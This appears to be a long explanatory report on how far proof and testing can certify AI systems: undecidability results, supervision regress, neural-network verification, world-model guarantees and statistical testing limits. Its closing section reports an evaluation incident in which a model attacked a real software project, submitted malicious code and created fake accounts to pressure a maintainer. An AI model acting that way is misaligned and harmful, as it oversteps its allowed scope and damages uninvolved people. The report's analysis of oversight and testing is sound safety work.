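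A checker might instead try to certify a system for all possible finite hardware at once. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can provide such a certificate either.

The undecidability and intractability results describe the worst case, and not every specification is intractable. Checkers can also give up completeness without losing much. A checker that may answer "unknown" can be sound and fast, and a buyer who treats "unknown" as "no" will turn down some safe systems but never accept an unsafe one. A checker that always answered "unknown" would also be sound and fast, so a checker's usefulness depends on how often it gives that answer on programs people want to use. Tools that prove that Windows device drivers always finish their work are useful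 because they don't answer "unknown" very often.

### A system that rewrites itself

The paper's second result concerns systems that modify themselves. Suppose a rule turns each version of a program into the next. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version will have the same safety status. He treats "keeps its safety status under this rule" as a non-trivial property of behaviour and applies Rice's theorem to it. He concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour, which he equates with narrow AI, can have a lasting certificate of safety.

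One condition is that two programs that behave identically must always behave identically to each other after they are changed. Trained networks don't generally meet this condition, because two networks with different weights can give identical outputs, and the same training step may then change those outputs in different ways.

His conclusion about lasting certificates doesn't follow from the theorem either. For example, version n of a program could print the number n and then install version n + 1. The program's behaviour would never stop changing, but it would provably never open a valve. This program isn't generally intelligent, but it shows that constant change alone doesn't prevent certification.

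A designer can also choose the rule for installing new versions of a system. If the rule requires a fixed, sound checker to first accept a proof that the new version is safe, an unsafe version can never replace a safe one. The theorem assumes that such a replacement happens at least once, so it doesn't apply to this system.

Gumbau Mezquita describes the drawbacks of this approach, known as proof-carrying code. The system has to wait for each check, or the new version will act for a while without a certificate. It also has to pass up safe improvements whose proofs are too complex for the checker. These requirements limit how fast and how far the system can improve, but they don't make it less safe. The system also must not be able to change or replace the checker. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, so it couldn't certify a replacement checker that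 relied on equally strong axioms.

People might also ask another AI system to do the checking. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this only moves the problem to the second system. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks sees only part of that system's behaviour, and someone could construct a system that behaves well on that part and badly elsewhere. A supervisor strong enough to represent all the system's behaviour is itself a general AI, so it needs a supervisor too. He directs this argument at scalable oversight, which is research on how people or AI systems can supervise systems at least as capable as themselves.

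The argument about weak supervisors is correct if they only watch what a system does on a finite set of inputs, but it fails if they can read a program or a proof. The proof about the drinks machine covered every payment without trying each one. If Claude wrote a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Lean's kernel could check it without being good at finding proofs. The regress is a more serious problem when a system can't supply a proof, as with most of what an assistant writes.

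### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan consider AI systems that may either answer a question or say "don't know". They define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, however often it abstains.
- A group of people trust it if they assume that it is accurate, whether they rely on proof, tests or both.
- It is a human-level reasoner if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

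Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three. In the simplest version, an AI system A judges whether programs always stop, and A itself always finishes. They write a program G that, like Charlesworth's CheckMate, makes any definite answer about itself wrong. G runs forever if A answers that G always stops, and stops immediately if A gives any other answer.

An accurate A therefore has to output "don't know", and G stops. People who trust A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G stops, even though A can't give that answer. Developers could train a new system to answer correctly about G, but someone could then write a similar program based on the new system.

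The result also applies to whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that A doesn't enter one itself. The problem remains even when the running time is limited. For any time limit T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that A can't classify in much less than T steps, although people who trust A have a short proof that the program doesn't stop within the limit. A similar result holds for systems that give probabilities. If those probabilities are always within 0.25 of the true ones, the system must abstain on some program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99.

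In the main argument, people's advantage over A comes from assuming that A is accurate. Without that assumption, they can prove only that G stops if A is accurate, and the theorem doesn't prevent A from proving this too. But A can't drop the condition and answer that G stops. A person faces the same difficulty with a program that simulates them, like the one that simulated Alice. In the simplest version of the argument, people don't need to trust A, because they can run G and watch it stop.

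Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, somewhat speculatively, that programs that call the AI system judging them may not be far-fetched when such systems have general-purpose capabilities. Even so, human-level reasoning in this strict sense is the easiest of the three properties to do without. Someone deciding whether to use a system would lose little if it output "don't know" for programs designed to contradict it.

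### Machines that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem and conclude that developers should build systems for which the safety question is decidable. They assume someone has written a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and approves or rejects the output. No algorithm can decide, for every AI model, whether all its outputs would pass. But developers can start with components that provably have the desired property and combine them in ways that provably preserve it.

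A standard neural network always halts, because one pass through its layers takes a fixed number of operations. If its input has L bits, a computer could try all 2ᴸ possible inputs and run the judge on each output. This would take far too long even for short inputs, because an input of 300 bits, or about 37 characters of plain text, has more possible values than the observable universe has atoms.

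Melo and colleagues also describe a much less demanding method. While the system is in use, the judge checks every output, and a default output that the judge approves replaces any it rejects. The proof that every output passes is very short, whatever the network has computed, because each output is either one the judge approved or the default. The filter takes extra computing and may block useful answers. They say the main difficulty is defining the judge.

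Loops can undermine these guarantees. A language model generates text until it produces an end marker, so developers set a maximum length. An agent calls the model repeatedly, so it needs a separate limit. A judge designed for single outputs may also miss harm that comes from a sequence of them.

Guaranteed halting is not enough to make other non-trivial properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues claim it is. Suppose a program receives a number n, runs P for n steps and issues the forbidden command if P has stopped by then. This program halts for every n, but it is safe for all n only if P never stops, so deciding whether it is safe would again solve the halting problem. The inputs have to be limited too, as they are in the neural network example.

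Gumbau Mezquita replies that restricting AI to finite, halting machines does not remove the difficulty. He concedes that one fixed finite system is decidable, but a system that modifies itself needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might adopt. He argues that Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a single algorithm that could check them all. Even one configuration may take too long to check in practice.

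Trying every input would indeed take too many resources. The argument from Trakhtenbrot's theorem, however, works only if the configurations can grow without limit. A data centre has a fixed amount of memory, and whether a guarantee holds for all the configurations that fit in it is decidable in principle. Neither objection rules out the output filter, because its proof doesn't require anyone to check each configuration. Gumbau Mezquita fairly says that such filters sacrifice generality, but a designer can choose to accept that.

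### The claims that survive

No checker can correctly determine for every possible program whether it is safe, so a regulator can't promise to do so for whatever developers submit. It can require developers to supply a safety proof with each program or to write programs in a restricted way, and reject everything else. Some safe programs will fail such a test however good the checker is, and a program that passes still isn't certain to be safe.

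No theorem discussed here shows that people can't verify a particular advanced AI system. A trained network that runs for a limited time on limited inputs is finite, so undecidability isn't the obstacle. The obstacle may well be the effort required, because training doesn't favour networks that are easy to prove things about, and nobody can reorganise a trained network as readily as a programmer reorganises code.

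The theorems also assume an exact specification, such as "never issues a forbidden command", but many uses of AI have no such specification. A medical assistant could recommend ten times the right dose without issuing a forbidden command.

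## What can be proved about software and about trained networks

Engineers have proved that some conventional programs, including a small operating system kernel, meet exact specifications. In 2026, AI made such proofs practical for many more programs. Researchers can also prove facts about trained networks, but so far only narrow ones, mostly about networks far smaller than a current language model.

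### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating system core that does only the most basic jobs, such as dividing up memory and passing messages, and leaves drivers and file systems to separate programs. It has about 8,700 lines of C, while Linux has nearly 4,000 times as much code. In 2009 its developers proved functional correctness, which means that the C code does only what the specification allows. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, they later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, and showed that the specification implies the security properties they wanted. Two of these are integrity (a program can't change data without permission) and confidentiality (it can't read data without permission).

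The proof has 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. It took 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). If the effort grew in proportion to the code, a similar proof for Linux would take about 74,000 person-years.

The developers list what they had to take for granted in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main assumptions are that:

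- the hardware works as the formal model describes, and nobody has tampered with it;
- the hand-written assembly code is correct (about 340 lines in the version for ARM processors);
- 1,200 lines of boot code have brought the kernel into a proper starting state;
- devices that can write directly to memory, such as some network cards, are absent or don't misbehave.

The developers know that the confidentiality proof also leaves out timing, so a program might learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes. The proof no longer applies if a cosmic ray changes a value in memory. The developers think a wrong assumption is much more likely than a mistake in the proof itself. Still, someone who wants to trust the kernel can check a short list of assumptions instead of thousands of lines of code.

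A bug can also lie in the software that a verified program runs on. The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes testing a verified version of zlib, a data-compression library, with automatically generated inputs. The tests exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the program needs in order to run but the proof had not covered.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

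Hardly any software project can spend 20 person-years on proof. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code for other programs to use). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

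The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it fails. Each fuzz test sends the generated data into a library through an entry point. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications and then wrote proofs for 239 entry points. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked the proofs.

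One such proof shows that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proof holds within a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never test them all.

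The guarantee also applies only to programs that do one thing at a time and have all their code in a single file. It doesn't automatically carry over to the same library on a phone with a different kind of processor, and it doesn't show that an image decoder produces the right picture unless the test checks for that.

Even so, the proofs revealed bugs that years of testing had missed. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude also repaired faulty programs and wrote new proofs for the repaired versions.

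In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make proofs much cheaper. He would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and he isn't worried about models writing nonsense proofs, because the proof checker would reject them.

### Proving a limit for a small network

A proof about a trained network has to work with weights instead of readable instructions. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two units:

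h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

Units of this kind, called ReLUs, replace negative numbers with 0 and leave positive numbers unchanged. The specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. Inputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give y = 0.7, which meets the specification, but there are infinitely many other inputs.

The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates a lower and upper bound for each quantity. Since x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ each lie between −1 and 1. Negative values then become 0, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove that y stays within 1.5. The method allows for h₁ and h₂ both being 1, which can't happen because x₁ would have to be both larger and smaller than x₂.

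Splitting the problem into two cases solves this:

- If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₂ is larger, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

One of the cases always applies, so y never exceeds 1, and the specification holds for every allowed input.

A tighter kind of bound makes the split unnecessary here. For any z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2, the straight line joining its values at the two ends. Applying this to both units gives

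y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out because the straight lines keep the information that both units depend on the same inputs, which interval bounds lose. In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the true values add up from layer to layer, so the best tools combine straight-line bounds with splitting into cases.

### Why the number of cases can double with each unit

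A ReLU unit either outputs 0 or passes its input on unchanged. If it is known which of these each unit does, the network reduces to simple sums, and a computer can easily find the largest output. But each unit doubles the number of possible cases, so 300 units could give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The actual number of cases is often much smaller. In the example, h₁ and h₂ can't both be positive, so two cases were enough instead of four. Restricting the inputs also helps. If x₁ is between 0.8 and 0.9 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.2, then x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.6, and neither unit needs to be split into cases. This is one reason researchers often try to prove properties about very small changes to an input.

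Tools can also split one unit at a time, a method called branch and bound. After each split, they calculate bounds for both cases, drop any case where the bound is already good enough, and continue with the rest. They can still end up splitting nearly every unit when the bounds stay loose.

### From collision avoidance to the 2026 competition

The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, became a standard test for these methods. Each of the 45 networks has 300 units. It takes five numbers describing the aircraft, scores five possible pieces of advice, and gives the one with the lowest score. Researchers wrote ten properties and applied four to all 45 networks and six to one network each, for a total of 186 problems. The original attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

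These problems are now easy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The property held in 139 cases. In the other 47, the tools found an input that violated it, which shows engineers exactly where the network goes wrong.

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems about 467 networks, whose sizes ranged from 275 to 138 million parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations. Its results on six groups of problems show how much the difficulty varies:

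| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Violated | Unsettled or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice follows set rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Drone controller | 275 | Flight stays stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same | 123 | 0 | 77 |
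| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewordings don't alter the label | 418 | 662 | 0 |

The 94 per cent figure applies to problems that participants proposed and voted for, so it doesn't mean that tools can verify 94 per cent of what people want to know about networks. A network's size isn't a reliable guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every problem about the largest network, but only 62 per cent of those about transformers less than a thousandth as large. These transformers were harder because they contain more kinds of calculation that are hard to bound, even though their designers had made them unusually shallow and narrow.

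Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, and nobody produced a counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had removed images for which a search found a violation, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal mistakes by the tools. Elsewhere in the competition, ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers, α,β-CROWN gave one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, gave 94.

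This is a weakness compared with the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where several small, independent programs checked every step. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require the tools to supply checkable proofs. Rounding can also make a verdict wrong for inputs very close to the limit, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers.

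Developers can train a network so that proofs about it are easier, but the proofs still fail for many inputs. One such classifier labelled 84 per cent of small photographs correctly. For 66 per cent of all the photographs, a tool could also prove that the label stayed correct when every colour value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. For a similar classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

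Language models are even harder to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, a small early language model with 124 million weights, would choose the same next token after a tiny change to the numbers representing its input. At one size of change, the method certified 40 per cent of 50 samples. It relies on a safety factor of 2, which the researchers chose because it produced no wrong certificates in 450 checks. With a factor of 1.5, it would have certified 54 per cent. Because the factor was chosen by experiment, the certificates are good evidence but not formal proof. Kimi K3 has more than 20,000 times as many weights as GPT-2, and anyone using it would want far more from it than keeping one token the same.

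### Logic puzzles inside a network

For one group of problems in the competition, the organisers built networks from 3-SAT puzzles instead of using trained ones. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find out whether the variables can be set to true or false in a way that satisfies every condition.

A ReLU can represent such a condition. If 1 means true and 0 means false, the unit

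max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

outputs 0 when the condition holds and 1 when it fails. Adding up one unit for each condition gives the number of failures, and a few more units rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some allowed input makes the total 0. To prove that the total is always at least 1 is to prove that the puzzle has no solution.

A method that quickly settled every question of this type about ReLU networks would therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle. Finding out whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given limit is NP-complete, which means that a violation is easy to confirm once found, and that every other problem whose solutions are easy to confirm can be translated into this one. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists expect, no method can solve all such problems in a time that grows only as a fixed power of their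 size. A computer can still eventually answer every question of this type, which is not true of the questions covered by Rice's theorem.

Some claims about how long verification must take relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT puzzles with n variables grows at least as fast as cⁿ, for some fixed number c greater than 1. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Claims that depended on the hypothesis have lost that support, but the NP-completeness result doesn't depend on it, and whether P equals NP remains open.

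The refutation doesn't automatically make networks easy to verify. A running time of 2^√n steps for n variables, for example, would grow more slowly than the hypothesis allowed, but a puzzle with 10,000 variables would still take about 10³⁰ steps. Translating a network into a 3-SAT puzzle can also require far more variables than the network has units, because the puzzle has to represent the arithmetic for every weight.

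NP-completeness also concerns only the worst cases. Four tools solved all 100 puzzle networks in the competition, which had up to 100 variables each.

### "Stays within 1.5" and "harms nobody"

The specification "y is at most 1.5 whenever x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1" refers only to the network's input and output numbers. Nobody can yet write "harms nobody" in this way. A network that helps to steer a car receives the colours of pixels, and no known formula identifies all the pixel patterns that show a person. Engineers train networks to recognise people largely because they lack such a formula.

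The usual way round this is to start with a photograph that a person has labelled and try to prove that the network gives the same label to every slightly different image. Such a proof covers only images close to that photograph. If the person's label was wrong, the proof shows that the network mislabels all of them.

The sentence classifiers in the competition show how much of a real purpose a formal property can leave out. One was meant to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is a robot, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. The other dealt with medical questions. The researchers generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to convert them all into lists of numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained those lists. The specification requires the classifier to give the right label at every point in the box.

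A user could phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, and some points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produces the numbers. So the 418 proofs don't establish that a chatbot will say it is a machine whenever someone asks.

Conventional software has a milder version of the problem. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that someone must specify how an application should behave before AI can verify it, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using it. seL4's developers also acknowledge that users may expect things that the proved properties don't include.

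An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much the specification matters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the code of programs with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program was supposed to follow. When the model wrote informal correctness proofs, it found all 21 bugs if it was given the rule and eight if it had to work out the rule from the code. When it instead reviewed the code and tried out suspicious inputs, it found 20 with the rule and 11 without it.

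Newer models are better at working out what a program should do. Using the same review method and no rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory, since the newer models recognised most of the older bugs by description. But Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised, while Sonnet 4.5 found none of them.

A model can do this because code contains traces of what its programmers intended, which are missing from a trained network's weights. AI could still help people write specifications for networks, but people would have to decide whether a proposed specification expresses what they want.

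### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a way to extend proof from programs to their effects on the world. This would require three components. A world model describes how an AI system's surroundings behave and respond to its actions, a safety specification states what must or must not happen, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result is a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

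A car that automatically follows another at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) can illustrate the three components. The specification is that the cars never touch. The world model assumes that the car in front slows by at most 9 metres per second every second, and that the following car starts braking within half a second and then slows by at least 6. With v for the speed, t for the delay, b for the following car's braking and a for the leading car's, the distance needed between them is

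vt + v²/(2b) − v²/(2a) = 15 + 75 − 50 = 40 metres

The verifier then has to prove that the controller never lets the distance fall below 40 metres at this speed. The controller may contain a trained network that nobody fully understands, as long as the verifier can bound what the network does.

Objections to the proposal mostly concern the world model. On a wet road the following car might slow by only 4 metres per second every second, and it would then need a gap of 77.5 metres. The proof for 40 metres would contain no mistake, but the cars could still collide. The model may also exclude something that happens, such as the car in front hitting a wall and stopping almost at once. seL4's developers likewise say of their much simpler case that some assumptions about the physical world always remain and that people have to check them by other means.

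A world model that usually predicts well doesn't solve this. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that safety can't be inferred from predictive accuracy alone, because errors in observation, memory or prediction can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the system updates itself. A braking model could be right on 99 days out of 100 and wrong on the one icy day. Searching for the best plan makes the problem worse. Among thousands of possible plans, some look excellent only because the model is wrong about them, and the search tends to pick those.

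In defence of the approach, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that the world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the setting require. The car's model can leave out the weather in another country, for example. Where the facts are uncertain, the model should make cautious assumptions. If engineers assume the weaker braking and have the car keep 77.5 metres of distance, it is safe on both dry and wet roads. The guarantee can also cover several world models if nobody knows which is right.

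However, cautious assumptions can make driving impractical. Other drivers will often pull into a gap of 77.5 metres, and a model that allowed for the car in front stopping instantly would require 127.5 metres. If a model allows for every conceivable event, a car may be able to pass verification only by staying parked.

Defenders can also reply that a system should keep checking its model while in use. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn world models that people or programs can analyse formally, and that the agents detect, measure and correct departures from the specification as they operate. The car could measure its own braking and increase the distance when the road is slippery. The paper presents the whole system as a vision, though it cites earlier work in which researchers learned world models with a measurable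 error. Past measurements can't rule out a larger error in a situation the agent hasn't met.

The defence is strongest when a system acts through a few channels whose effects engineers can already calculate, such as brakes, valves or doses of a single drug. A general-purpose assistant acts mostly by telling people things. To prove that its advice harms nobody, a verifier would need a model of how different people interpret the advice and what they do next, and no one has such a model that is accurate enough for a proof.

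For some tasks, developers could avoid having to verify a network by having AI write a conventional program and a proof, then using only the program. A valve controller could be built this way, and engineers could read its code as well as check its proof. The method doesn't help with tasks that nobody knows how to program, such as recognising a pedestrian.

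## How much testing can show before a system is used

A proof that a system recognises pedestrians correctly would need an exact specification, which nobody can write, so developers have to rely on testing. A person can look at a photograph and judge whether the network was right without stating a rule for it. If a system passes every test, simple probability gives a limit on how often it is likely to fail. That limit is good enough for many uses but far too weak for the most dangerous ones, and it holds only if the tests resemble real use.

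### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a system fails each trial independently with the same unknown probability p. Its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with a 1 per cent failure rate therefore has a 4.9 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 trials in a row. After 300 straight passes, it is reasonable to think the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

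(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 100, and after 3 million it is about 1 in a million. A system with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial. This doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95 per cent chance of having a failure rate below the bound.

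Whether a bound on a system's failure rate is good enough depends partly on how much people use the system. A chatbot that holds 10 million conversations a day and fails in one out of every million will fail ten times a day on average.

One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. If engineers then fix the fault, they have a new program, so strictly speaking they must start counting trials again from zero.

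Someone also has to decide whether each result was correct. At a minute per trial, 3 million trials would take a person 50,000 hours. Another AI model can judge the results instead, but it makes mistakes too. If it misses half of all failures, n trials with no reported failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 6/n.

### One failure in a billion hours

For systems that run continuously, engineers count hours instead of trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, they would need about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine.

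Littlewood and Strigini wrote *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) because some safety-critical systems had requirements this strict, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They argued that the requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the state of the art. Developers usually don't rigorously demonstrate that software in the most critical roles meets its requirements.

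Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that only just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 machines running at once, that would still take 114 years, and budgets rarely allow more than ten to be tested.

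Engineers can estimate how many repairs a program needs by extrapolating from the bugs they have already fixed, but this may not save testing time. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair but on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would be so rare that it would take about 340,000 years of running to show up.

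The amount of testing a system needs depends more on how many decisions it makes than on how many hours it runs. A flight control system responds to ten or more inputs a second. If a system received only one input a day, and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, it would need only about 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target. Few life-critical systems act that rarely and can be tested that quickly, but the example shows that the obstacle isn't the same for every system. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

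IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level. The standard also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out.

### Parallel tests, simulation and prior evidence

A trained network is much easier to copy than a flight computer. About 1.4 million copies running continuously could accumulate 3 billion hours of testing in three months. But the copies all have the same weights, so if they receive the same inputs, they mostly repeat the same trial. Parallel testing therefore helps only to the extent that testers can find different, realistic inputs.

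Simulation can supply many test journeys, and it can concentrate on dangerous conditions. Suppose one car journey in 100 takes place on ice. After 3,000 simulated journeys on ice without a failure, the failure rate there is probably below 1 in 1,000, so ice probably adds at most 1 failure in 100,000 journeys overall. Testers who picked journeys at random would need 300,000 without a failure to establish the same bound. But the bound applies only to the simulator, where tyres may grip better than real ones.

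Engineers have also tried having separate teams write versions of the same program, then using the output that most versions agree on. Extra versions, like extra checkers for a proof, don't help much unless they fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can confirm that independence by experiment when failures are very rare. Different AI models may be even more likely to fail together, since developers often train them on much of the same text.

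Engineers can support a stronger claim by combining test results with what they already know about a system than by using the results alone. Suppose they think there is an 80 per cent chance that a system practically never fails, a 10 per cent chance that it fails once in 1,000 trials, and a 10 per cent chance that it fails once in a million. It then passes 10,000 trials. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing them all, so the engineers can almost rule that out. But a system that fails once in a million would pass them all 99 per cent of the time, and the engineers should raise their probability for that rate slightly, to 11 per cent. The tests barely help them distinguish such a system from one that practically never fails.

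Confidence that the system is in the excellent group has to come from evidence other than testing, such as a proof or long experience with a nearly identical design. Engineers have little such evidence about a new trained network. Even for conventional software, Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability.

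### When use differs from the tests

The inputs a system receives in use often differ from those in its tests, which researchers call distribution shift. Suppose a network that picks out rotten apples makes no mistakes in a test on 3,000 summer apples, so its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. In autumn, a variety with rough brown skin makes up a fifth of the crop, and the network rejects a quarter of these apples although they are sound. It then fails on at least 5 per cent of all apples, fifty times the bound, which was calculated correctly but applies only to apples like those tested.

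The overall failure rate is an average over the kinds of input, weighted by how common each one is:

failure rate in use = Σ (share of each kind in use) × (failure rate for that kind)

If the summer test had included enough brown-skinned apples, the testers could have put the autumn shares into this formula and predicted the problem. They can't do this for a kind of input that was missing from the test. Testers of a sorting machine can at least ask the growers which apples are coming. Nobody has a list of what people will ask a general-purpose assistant, and people change what they ask once they find out what it can do.

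The formula also doesn't account for people who try to make a system fail. They look for the inputs it handles worst, so a low failure rate on typical inputs gives little protection against them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that standard tests limit the computing an AI agent can use. When AISI raised the limits, the agents' measured capability changed. A test with a low limit may therefore miss something that a model can do for a customer who pays for more computing.

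### Weak spots behind a good average

Even when a test resembles real use, people can miss a serious weakness if they look only at the average result. If a system gets 50 of 10,000 cases wrong, it is right 99.5 per cent of the time. But if 40 of those mistakes are in a group of only 100 cases, it is wrong 40 per cent of the time for that group. To find such weaknesses, testers have to report results for each important group separately and include enough cases from each. Even if a system makes no mistakes in 100 cases from a group, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate for that group is below about 3 per cent.

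An average score also doesn't show whether a system fails occasionally on every question or always on a few. A model that answers 97 per cent of questions correctly might get each question wrong 3 times in 100, or it might get 3 questions in 100 wrong every time. Asking each question several times and taking the most common answer would help in the first case but not the second. Testers can't tell the two cases apart if they ask each question only once.

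Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested how consistently 18 models answer 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions come in families of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly. They averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related variants, and all five scored 100 per cent when one success in four was enough. They were generally able to answer the questions, but not every time. For the least consistent of the 18 models, the gap between the consistency score and the one-in-four score was 80 percentage points.

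Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Someone who plans to use a model only for text would therefore learn more from its text scores than from its overall average.

Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five models, some of them older, had got wrong in four attempts, so these figures don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. But inconsistency still matters there, because many jobs have several steps. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 97 per cent of the time, and mistakes are independent, it completes the whole job correctly 54 per cent of the time.

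### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in a test than in use, because its input can contain signs of the test and the model may respond to them.

AISI ran into a version of this problem in July 2026, while testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had given the models access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to find out what they could do. After its first attempts at the task failed, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real, unrelated software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the attack did not succeed.

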